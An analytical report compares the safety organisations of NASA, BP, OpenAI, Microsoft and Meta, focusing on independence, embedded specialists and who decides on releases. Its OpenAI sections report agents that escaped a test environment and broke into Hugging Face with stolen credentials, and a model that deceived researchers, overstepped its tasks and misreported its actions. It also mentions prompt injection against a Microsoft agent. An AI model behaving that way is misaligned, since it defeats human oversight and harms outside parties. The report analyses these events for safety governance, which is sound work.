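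By the time of its *ASAP Annual Report for 2024* (2025), the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had focused on leadership, risk management and safety culture for two years. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), the panel's next report, released in February 2026, set four conditions for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, enough resources, and lasting support from leaders. The article adds that the panel doubted NASA could maintain effective oversight while losing staff and changing leaders. The panel also thought that fixed-price contracts for new spacecraft had blurred the division of responsibility between NASA and its contractors.

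NASA's staff losses were large. In 2025 the government twice offered NASA employees deferred resignation, and NASA also allowed early retirement, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General (2026). SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that the cuts would leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960. Technical authority can formally remain in place after such cuts while the people who exercise it have less time for each project.

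NASA has begun to reverse a policy from the 1990s, when it cut mandatory shuttle inspections by more than half and replaced "oversight" of its main contractor's work with "insight", which mostly meant reviewing the contractor's data. The Columbia board criticized the change. After Starliner, NASA promised to rebuild its own expertise and return to oversight, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). NASA also announced that Isaacman plans to turn some contractors' jobs into civil service posts. It is too early to know whether this will make up for the departures.

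### BP before and after Texas City

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported two years later that BP had given refinery managers considerable freedom without clearly defining their responsibilities for process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous substances. Decentralization suited BP's business because local managers knew their plants and could be held to profit targets, but those managers also decided how much of the profit to spend on preventing rare disasters.

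BP ran a programme to change the refinery's safety culture only a few months before the explosion. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studied the accident, describes it in *The use and abuse of culture* (2018). Workers attended workshops on spotting early signs of danger, became good at it and started reporting what they saw. BP had not assigned extra staff to deal with the reports, so no action followed and the workers became disillusioned. Aid agencies made a similar mistake when they trained staff in gender analysis but gave nobody the time or authority to act on it.

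After Texas City, BP appointed a head of safety for the whole company, but this did not settle how much power safety staff would have in each business. ProPublica's *The Questions BP Didn’t Answer* (2010) includes a question about Alaska, where the local BP company had reportedly moved its safety and environment team down a level, so that it no longer reported directly to the president. If the question was accurate, the team lost its independent voice while BP's leaders were promising to focus on safety.

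On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by the contractor Transocean. The explosion killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists corporate governance and safety culture among the key issues. BP's leaders had reason to know about many of the company's weaknesses, because investigators had described them after Texas City. A commentary from the Belfer Center, *How BP Commission Dropped Ball*, argues that the official inquiry should have found out why the leaders' attention to safety failed to prevent the spill.

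### BP's safety and operational risk function

Bob Dudley, BP's incoming chief executive, announced a new safety and operational risk function in September 2010. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP sets up safety division, restructures upstream*, it would have its own experts inside BP's operating units, including refineries and exploration projects, and authority to intervene in all the company's technical work. It would also make sure every operation met common standards.

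Claims Journal's *BP to Restructure, Create New Safety Unit* (2010) reported that Mark Bly, the new head of safety, would have representatives in each business who could intervene if they thought its practices fell short of BP's standards. A BP spokesman said that under the arrangement after Texas City, earlier safety chiefs had lacked representatives with this power. BP also said it was reviewing its bonuses, which critics thought encouraged managers to put profit ahead of safety.

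Suppose a refinery manager wants to postpone the inspection of a corroded pipe until after a busy season. If the safety engineer were on the refinery's own staff, the manager could overrule them. Under BP's design, the engineer would still work at the refinery every day and might know about the corrosion before anyone wrote a report, but would answer to the safety function. The engineer could intervene, and could take the dispute up a separate line to Bly and then Dudley. The manager could also take the dispute to Dudley, so someone senior would have to decide and would be responsible if the pipe burst.

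By June 2011 the function was fully operational and Bly reported directly to Dudley, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011). Bly wrote in a note to staff that he was "enthused" by its progress. Hopkins gave a more useful endorsement when he told a chemical engineering magazine that the design had significantly improved BP's process safety (Kerin, *Legislation has been Transformed, Organisations not so much*, 2024).

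Hopkins gave no figures, and he was recommending the same design to other companies. BP had also sold many operations after the spill, including the Texas City refinery, and regulators had tightened the rules for offshore drilling. Either change could have reduced accidents without the new function. A record of how often the function's staff intervened, how often managers objected, and whose decision stood would be the most useful evidence. Without that record, BP is a good example of how to organize embedded specialists, but only weak evidence that the arrangement prevents disasters.

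### Hopkins's argument that structure creates culture

Companies often respond to an accident by trying to change employees' attitudes. Hopkins argues in *Organising for Safety* (2019) that this seldom works because an organization's culture is "determined to a large extent by its organisational structure" (quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure*, 2019). He argues that decentralized structures let production and profit take precedence over safety. SafetyAtWorkBlog notes that he compares companies' organization charts before and after disasters.

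In his 2018 talk, Hopkins defined culture as what a group habitually does, because managers can see and change practices more easily than values. If people have to behave differently for long enough, their beliefs tend to follow. For example, many drivers who thought seat belts were unnecessary before the law required them now feel uneasy without one.

Hopkins used railways as an example of a strong culture that nobody created with workshops. An inquiry into a train crash at Glenbrook, Australia, found that a culture of punctuality had contributed, because the driver was speeding to make up time. Hopkins traced this culture to a large organization that existed to make trains run on time. Staff recorded delays, supervisors questioned late drivers, and senior managers received punctuality figures twice a day. A company that wanted the same commitment to safety would need similar numbers of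 people to measure safety, and managers who reacted to the results.

In the 2024 interview, Hopkins said that technical experts should take an active part in the work of each business unit but answer to a separate function, whose head reports to the chief executive. Senior people in that function should evaluate the experts' performance. The experts should not receive bonuses for production, profit or cost reduction. These conditions apply to engineers in general, not only to staff with "safety" in their job titles.

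The Columbia board agreed that structure mattered but thought culture could persist through reorganizations. Hopkins calls it nonsense that changing a large company's culture takes five to seven years. He says culture begins to change as soon as top managers behave differently and there are consequences. NASA's history after Challenger seems to support the board, since a new safety office did not end the old habits. But Hopkins could answer that NASA had changed the organization chart without moving the money. NASA's history is compatible with both views, so it is hard to use as a test of either.

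Hopkins's theory also depends on leaders acting first. He says that an organization's structure reflects the priorities of those at the top, who often respond to regulators, the public or shareholders. In the interview, he warned that companies change after an accident that threatens their survival, then tend to return to their old ways as memories fade and people leave. A separate safety function might slow that return, but a later chief executive can abolish it.

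### The risk of losing touch with operations

Critics of central functions reply that specialists who leave the operating team soon lose touch with its work, and NASA's experience also partly supports this view. The Columbia board found that system safety engineers were separated from mainstream engineering and too weak to influence the shuttle's design. The Asian Development Bank risked a similar separation when it moved its gender experts into one division.

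The Navy's reactor programme tried to avoid this by regularly rotating key headquarters staff into field positions. Its director served for at least eight years, and the programme kept a written history of the reasons for every technical requirement. BP placed its safety staff in the operating units permanently. Rotation takes experienced people away from headquarters, but a specialist who spends years at the same refinery may come to think like its managers, regardless of who appraises the specialist's work. The board had the same worry about inspectors at Kennedy, though they also reported to the directorate they inspected.

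Under Hopkins's model, managers may also treat safety as the specialists' job, especially once a specialist has approved a plan. A company can reduce this danger by keeping the manager accountable for the result even after the specialist's approval.

### Why accident investigations are weak evidence about structure

Investigators study organizations that have had accidents, which can make a common arrangement look dangerous. Suppose 80 of 100 companies pay their safety staff from project budgets and the other 20 pay centrally. If 5% of each group has a disaster, investigators will study five companies and find that four paid safety staff from project budgets. Project funding will then look dangerous, even though the disaster rate was the same in both groups.

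The shuttle programme flew 87 missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents without losing a crew, while it continued to pay for its own safety checks. Those flights show that the arrangement could exist for years without causing a disaster, but not that it was safe, since foam had often hit the shuttle on earlier flights. Nobody investigated the successful flights as thoroughly as Columbia's last one.

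Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Before foam caused the Columbia accident, it was one of 5,396 hazards on NASA's list of critical items. In 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the new contract that moved much of the shuttle's safety work to a private company, and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks. The Columbia board, which reviewed the contract after the accident, judged it much more harshly.

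The board tried to correct for this by studying organizations with good safety records. It reported that launches checked by the Aerospace Corporation, an independent body that advises the US Air Force, failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the board chose its examples because they had succeeded, and the Air Force and commercial companies may have differed in their rockets, budgets and missions. A fair test would also include organizations that had accidents despite having independent safety staff.

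The warnings of 1990, 1999 and 2002 are better evidence, because reviewers criticized the safety staff's dependence before Columbia's last flight. But reviewers also warn many organizations that never have a disaster. The board's account of the flight adds a plausible link between that dependence and the outcome, since safety staff attended the important meetings and said little. It is still only a reasonable guess that staff paid by headquarters would have spoken up.

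## OpenAI: safety teams dissolved or moved into research, 2024 to 2026

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP gave its safety specialists a separate head so that they would not depend on the managers whose work they checked. OpenAI has mostly done the opposite. Between May 2024 and February 2026, it closed three teams that worked on the long-term dangers of its technology or on the company's mission. In July 2026, it put its safety teams under an executive who also leads research. According to the *Financial Times*, it then disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe, though OpenAI denies this.

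No outside body has investigated these changes the way the Columbia board investigated NASA. Outsiders know about them from leaked memos, company statements and former employees, some of whom left angry. Those sources are good enough for dates and job titles, but outsiders still have to guess at much of how safety staff and researchers now work together.

### The first three teams to close

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its two heads, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Leike had been disagreeing with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. He wrote that "safety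 culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI co-founder John Schulman was due to take over Leike's responsibilities, according to techyes, but left for Anthropic, a competitor, that August.

OpenAI next broke up its AGI Readiness team, whose leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Meyer (2024) explained in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the team thought about policies to help both OpenAI and society at large. When he resigned, Brundage wrote that the team's economists would move under the company's chief economist, the other staff would join various teams, and some projects would go to a new team called Mission Alignment.

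Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced Mission Alignment a month earlier, with Joshua Achiam as its head. Its job was to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In or shortly before February 2026, OpenAI disbanded this team too and transferred its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and left in July. Any projects that Mission Alignment had inherited from AGI Readiness therefore had to move a second time or stop.

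The three teams did different work, though people often count their closures together. Mission Alignment promoted the company's mission, while Superalignment, which The Next Web calls its predecessor, did technical research. The closures show that work without a product or a deadline tended to lose its dedicated staff, and each one left nobody whose main job was to see that the work continued. They don't show that OpenAI became more careless about releases, because none of the three teams was responsible for testing new models before release or approving their launch.

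### Safety teams under a vice president of research

The July 2026 change affected work much closer to the products. Johannes Heidecke had led OpenAI's safety systems group since 2024, and his responsibilities included training models to behave as intended and testing them for dangerous capabilities. On 10 July *Wired* reported that he was leaving and that safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. The Next Web counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

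Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff. He wanted safety work to be "integrated with frontier-model development" (work on the company's most capable models). He also wanted safety staff to influence models, products and launches earlier and more directly.

This argument from timing is a strong one for AI. OpenAI trains its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) partly by rewarding them for success. Paul Christiano, who helped develop a widely used training method of this kind, warned in September 2026 that such rewards could lead agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. If researchers plan to reward an agent only for finishing a task, a safety specialist in the planning meeting can suggest also penalizing it for opening files without permission. By the time a reviewer sees the finished model, the agent may already have learned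 to hide what it does.

The change also affects what happens when safety staff and researchers disagree. BP's design let such disputes go up to the chief executive. At OpenAI, a dispute between a safety lead and a research lead can now end with Glaese, who is responsible for both. This may work well if she takes safety seriously, because she can change the research plan herself. But if she decides in favour of research, the chief executive and the board may never hear about the dispute. NASA had a more extreme version of this problem at Johnson Space Center, where one official had to review his own work.

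### The two accounts of Preparedness

The Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI), all of whom reported to Jain.

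The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) first repeated the *Financial Times* report and then added OpenAI's denial. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

Neither side disputes that separate senior people are responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, or that these people work within existing teams. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to a narrower role studying the implications of AI that can improve itself. In its reply, OpenAI identified Jain as head of safety but did not name a new head of Preparedness.

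The disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. If Preparedness no longer has its own head, it has stopped being a specialist unit, even if its former members still meet and use the name. But OpenAI doesn't describe full dispersal either, and its statement is compatible with two arrangements. If the three leaders and the people who work for them all report to Jain, they are embedded specialists with a separate head, at least up to the level of Glaese, who oversees both safety and research. If only the leaders report to Jain, and the people who run the tests depend on research managers for pay and promotion, the arrangement is much weaker.

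Dividing the work by subject also makes it harder to assess dangers that involve more than one subject. An agent might be moderately good at both hacking and improving other AI systems. The cybersecurity leader could reasonably conclude that its hacking is manageable, and the self-improvement leader could conclude much the same about its research skills, but someone still has to assess what the agent could do with both. That was part of the job of a single Preparedness team. Jain can do it now, but she also has to manage the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

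In favour of splitting the team, The Next Web pointed out that people can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, and that many security organizations have moved specialists into engineering teams.

OpenAI described the change as streamlining. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The company had already closed Sora, its video generator. The reports contain no evidence that Altman regarded safety as another side quest. An upcoming share sale gives a company reason both to cut costs and to avoid a disaster that would frighten investors.

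### Departures and the promise of computing power

Two people led Superalignment, and one person led each of the other four groups when OpenAI closed or reorganized it. Of those six, only Scandinaro was still at the company in late August 2026. Several less senior researchers had also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in August 2024 that resignations had decimated the staff who worked on keeping a future AGI safe. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Fortune (2024) named eight people who had recently left, including Schulman.

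The departures continued in 2026. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year in the job, according to Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. But many executives with no safety role left around the same time, including the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. One of Axios's sources called the departures an overdue removal of leaders who had performed poorly. Safety staff may therefore have left partly because of turbulence across OpenAI rather than a push against safety in particular.

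Counting departures is also a poor way to measure safety capacity in a company that hires quickly. An outsider would need to know how many full-time safety staff OpenAI had before and after each reorganization, and how much of their time now goes to ordinary research. The departures are better evidence of lost institutional knowledge. A new head of safety can read the test results for an earlier model, but may not know which tests nearly failed or what the company promised to fix later.

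Safety researchers also need computing power to train and run models when testing their ideas. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a 20% share, but dissolved the team about a year later, in May 2024. That left no Superalignment team to ask for the share, although other teams could still use computing power for safety research. Leike said when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The promise resembles UNDP's 20% commitment on gender, which also faded within a few years. OpenAI could make a future promise easier to check by publishing how much computing power safety research uses each year.

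### Who decides whether to release a model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company should handle dangerous capabilities. David Robinson led the drafting of the current framework, according to a report on his resignation by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (*OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, 2026). The version published in April 2025 covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, the same three fields that an OpenAI spokesperson listed in August 2026. If a model reaches the "high" threshold in any of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches the "critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

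Several groups take part in these decisions, and they differ in how much they depend on the company's managers.

| Who | Part in the decision | Dependence on managers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in each field | Test the model and report what it can do | Their leaders report to Jain, and safety teams come under the vice president of research and safety |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends whether the safeguards are adequate | OpenAI's leaders appoint its members |
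| Chief executive, or someone he chooses | Decides whether to accept the recommendation | Runs the company |
| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Oversees the decision and can prevent a release | Directors supervise managers but rely on staff for information |

Under the 2025 framework, the Preparedness team could supply evidence and advice, but the company's leaders made the decision. The Next Web therefore overstated the team's power when it wrote that a named team "owned that call" under the old structure. Splitting up the team did not remove a veto, but it may have made the evidence harder to assemble. It also left no single group that directors or regulators could question about all of a model's catastrophic risks.

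The board committee has the final say on releases, as Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Someone with another job can refuse a launch more easily than an employee who hopes for promotion. But Kolter and his colleagues, like Oxfam's trustees, can only judge risks that someone reports to them.

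On paper, OpenAI does better than most of the aid agencies, because particular people have the power to stop a release. It is less clear who answers for a mistake. If a subject leader missed a danger, the advisory group accepted the leader's report, and the chief executive followed the group's advice, responsibility would be as diffuse as it was for gender at DFID. Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's safety incidents by early September, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked what he thought of the company's approach to safety.

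Robinson resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at OpenAI, where he had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He thought the company needed to change its culture, not just add rules. He argued in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI had succeeded by releasing products, looking for problems and fixing them. He wrote that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

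Robinson recommended learning from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, also quoted a company spokesperson, who said OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models in use. These changes are sensible, but they don't address Robinson's complaint that the company leaves too little time for care between launches.

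### Two models that OpenAI held back

In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cybersecurity capabilities had reached the critical threshold. The Preparedness team had reportedly ended just before this. The slowdown suggests that the reorganization did not destroy OpenAI's ability to restrain itself. People still tested the model and reported an unwelcome result, and someone with authority acted on it, even though the company was competing for customers and preparing to sell shares.

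The slowdown is encouraging, but it came too soon to show how the new arrangement performs. The staff who assessed the model had probably learned their methods under the old arrangement, and expertise usually lasts longer than a few weeks. Norad, for example, still had former gender advisers among its focal points after it abolished the full-time post. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny in August, which would have made a serious cyber risk hard to ignore. The Next Web pointed out that the company had not said who made the decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was the subject leaders, Jain, Altman or the board committee.

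A second decision came nearly two months after the reorganization, when OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), in tests the model did not always follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

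Jain explained that the new model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what people had authorized and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Kanchwala (2026) reported her explanation in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* and added that OpenAI had meant to use the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool.

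The cancellation is stronger evidence for the new structure than the August slowdown. A sign-off means little if nobody has ever refused one, and OpenAI cancelled this launch only weeks before it was due. Its head of safety also gave specific reasons in public. Chen had promised that integration would give safety staff more influence over launches, and an outsider would expect to see a cancellation like this if he was right.

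Still, OpenAI's safety and business interests were largely aligned. Customers don't want a coding tool that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, to sell in the meantime. A harder case would be a reliable, popular model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Safety staff would have to argue against a product with no visible defects, and the company would lose more by listening to them.

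### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information they needed for a task (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August.

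The break-in, the move of safety teams under Glaese and the reported end of Preparedness all became public within about six weeks, but their dates do not support treating them as one continuous decline. The break-in came before the change to Preparedness, so that change cannot have caused it. The Next Web reported that the agents' escape had gone on for months before anyone caught it. If so, the escape also began before Glaese took over, while OpenAI still had a separate head of safety systems and a Preparedness team whose purpose was to anticipate such dangers.

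This doesn't prove that the old structure caused the break-in either. The Preparedness team may have had no say over how researchers isolated their tests from the internet, or may have warned about the problem and lost the argument. Likewise, OpenAI may have slowed down in August because of the new structure, because the break-in had alarmed its leaders, or because the next model was more dangerous.

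Robinson's criticism suggests another explanation. A company that rushes from one launch to the next might both set up its tests carelessly and keep reorganizing its safety teams. The reorganizations and the break-in would then share a cause, much as weak leadership in aid agencies could explain both the loss of gender specialists and the poor results. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need to know which safety specialists reviewed the testing environment, whether any objected, and who had the authority to stop the tests.

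### Whether safety staff can still object

In September, Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a research centre on AI alignment, joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the Safety and Security Committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that people should judge OpenAI by its "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI's committee now has a director who can question a safety test in technical detail, while Oxfam's trustees had no comparable expert on safeguarding.

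An objection must still reach the committee, and events in the following weeks may have made some employees less willing to raise one. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. A week later the three published a letter to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied mishandling sensitive information and said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026).

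Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working to ensure that people could still monitor what advanced models do. According to the letter, he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and board members and executives had supported his work. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive "within minutes".

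OpenAI said its investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' work but said the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken or how it protects employees who raise safety concerns. Bot Mutiny found no outside review that tested either side's account.

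OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. Information about a break-in or an unreleased model could help attackers and competitors, and an employee with sincere safety concerns can still break a reasonable rule. An employer may also have legal reasons to say little about a dismissal. But according to Chan, Balesni believed that the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. All three had posted on X in September about safety or the need to slow AI development.

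Colleagues might become more cautious even if OpenAI was entirely right. The researchers said that the company was still developing its policies while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. If employees don't know what the three did wrong, they can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are safe, so the cautious choice is to say less to everyone, including evaluators OpenAI has hired. According to 爱范儿, Achiam, who no longer worked at OpenAI, accepted that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he thought it mattered a great deal what kind of information they were supposed to have mishandled.

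This is a particular problem for a company that has moved its safety staff into research. An evaluator such as METR can give OpenAI's researchers some of the outside support that Schlanger thought internal offices needed. But an embedded specialist who disagrees with a research leader and cannot safely talk to outsiders has to rely on the advisory group and the board committee. The three researchers addressed their letter to both, but only after losing their jobs.

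The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors within the company. OpenAI said it agreed, and has also accepted outside auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House. Auditors whose careers do not depend on OpenAI's managers could raise objections that an employee might withhold. They would still need employees to tell them where to look, so OpenAI would have to make clear what staff may tell them.

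## Microsoft and Meta: responsible-AI staff moved into product teams

Microsoft and Meta moved their "responsible AI" specialists closer to their products in 2022 and 2023, several years before OpenAI did. Both companies were hurrying to build products on new AI models that could write text and create images. The specialists worked on harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and dangerous or offensive output. Microsoft kept a central office that writes rules and reviews its riskiest products. Meta automated most of its product risk reviews in 2025 and then cut more than 100 jobs in its risk division.

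### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. The team worked with product teams that were still deciding what to build, and invented Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined how their product might hurt someone. A separate group, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote the company's general rules. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, product staff often read those rules and did not know how to apply them. A former member said the Ethics and Society team's job was to show them how, and to write rules where none existed.

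In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and transferred most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told the team that chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, Montgomery refused. He denied that the team was going away and said it was "evolving toward putting more of the energy within the individual product teams".

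The remaining staff found it hard to carry out their plans with so few people. On 6 March 2023, only five months after Montgomery's assurance, they learned on a call with him that Microsoft was closing the team. The company was laying off 10,000 people at the time, so it may not have singled the team out.

A 2022 memo gives some idea of what Microsoft lost. The team had tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and found that typing an artist's name and a medium such as "painting" produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their real work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo. Both statements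 could be true if the company made other changes.

The team could only give advice, but its job was to look for problems that nobody had yet put on a checklist.

### How Microsoft's central office works with product teams

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the system that remained and has since grown. A Responsible AI Council of vice presidents from all parts of the business meets every quarter, led by Scott and by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Leaders in each division put new policies into practice, and "responsible AI champions" in the product groups advise their colleagues and help them apply the rules day to day.

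When a team wants to release a generative AI product or feature, an employee answers a few factual questions about it. Microsoft's software uses the answers to choose which requirements apply, and Microsoft says it checks the quality of these choices. The team tests the product and adds safeguards, and reviewers look at the results before release.

The Office of Responsible AI also runs a "Sensitive Uses" programme for products that could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

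Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, went through this review. Specialists outside the product team, from the Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's red team (which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses), identified the main dangers and so helped decide what the product team had to test. One danger was that a web page or document could contain instructions that hijack the agent. The product team ran its own tests for these dangers and added safeguards, so that Cowork needs the user's permission before it sends or changes anything. Microsoft gave a limited group access in March 2026 and released Cowork generally in June.

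Microsoft's developers identified violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks of MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2. They did not list imitation of living artists, which the Ethics and Society team had warned about in 2022. Microsoft may deal with that problem through its copyright rules. But developers already know to test for violence and nudity, whereas someone had to notice the problem with artists before anyone could test for it.

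Microsoft has rebuilt some of this early work inside the central office. In 2025 the office started a programme to advise teams on new capabilities that formal policy doesn't yet cover, such as AI that remembers its users or operates a computer.

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft's central reviewers handled nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about 48 a week, and more than 450 Sensitive Use cases, or about nine a week. The red team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025, roughly one for every 25 generative AI reviews. Most products therefore depend on tests by their own developers and on reviewers who read the results. These figures show that Microsoft uses the process widely, but they don't measure how often reviewers refuse or delay a release.

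Microsoft's description of the champions would fit either BP's embedded safety engineers or the focal points in aid agencies.

Scott's role on the council helps because he has the authority to make product teams follow the rules, and specialists who persuade him will get results. But Montgomery attributed the breakup of the Ethics and Society team to demands for speed from Scott and one other executive.

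### How Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team

In 2018 Facebook (now Meta) put Joaquin Quiñonero Candela in charge of responsible AI. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* describes him as an architect of the company's recommendation algorithm. His new task was to reduce the algorithm's tendency to promote disinformation and hate speech. He left in 2021.

Meta closed two teams in just over a year. In September 2022, while cutting costs, it disbanded Responsible Innovation, which looked for ethical problems in its products, according to Fortune (2022). TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* notes that Meta laid off some of the Responsible AI team in 2023. That November, Meta divided the rest among other groups. Reuters (2023) reported that most would move to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure. Meta said it wanted these employees closer to the development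 of its core products and technologies, and that they would continue to work on preventing harm from AI.

This argument was reasonable because generative AI was changing quickly and its developers needed advice. But a specialist who joins the generative AI group has less time for the recommendation algorithm, which was the original reason for the work and still determined what billions of people saw. Because of the earlier layoffs, the team that Meta spread out was also smaller than it had been at the start of the year.

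### Meta's automated risk review

Until 2025, human reviewers had to approve changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before they reached billions of users. The reviewers checked, for example, whether a change would expose private information, harm children or spread false claims. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) uses internal documents to describe a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

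Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. An AI system usually returns an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the steps the team must take to reduce them. The team then confirms that it has taken these steps and launches the change. Human review is no longer the default, but people still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk and those whose teams ask for more advice.

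Meta wanted to simplify decisions and release products faster. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, wrote in March 2025 that the company was "empowering product teams". Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using human expertise for new and complicated questions. But according to the documents, it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which are hard to call low-risk.

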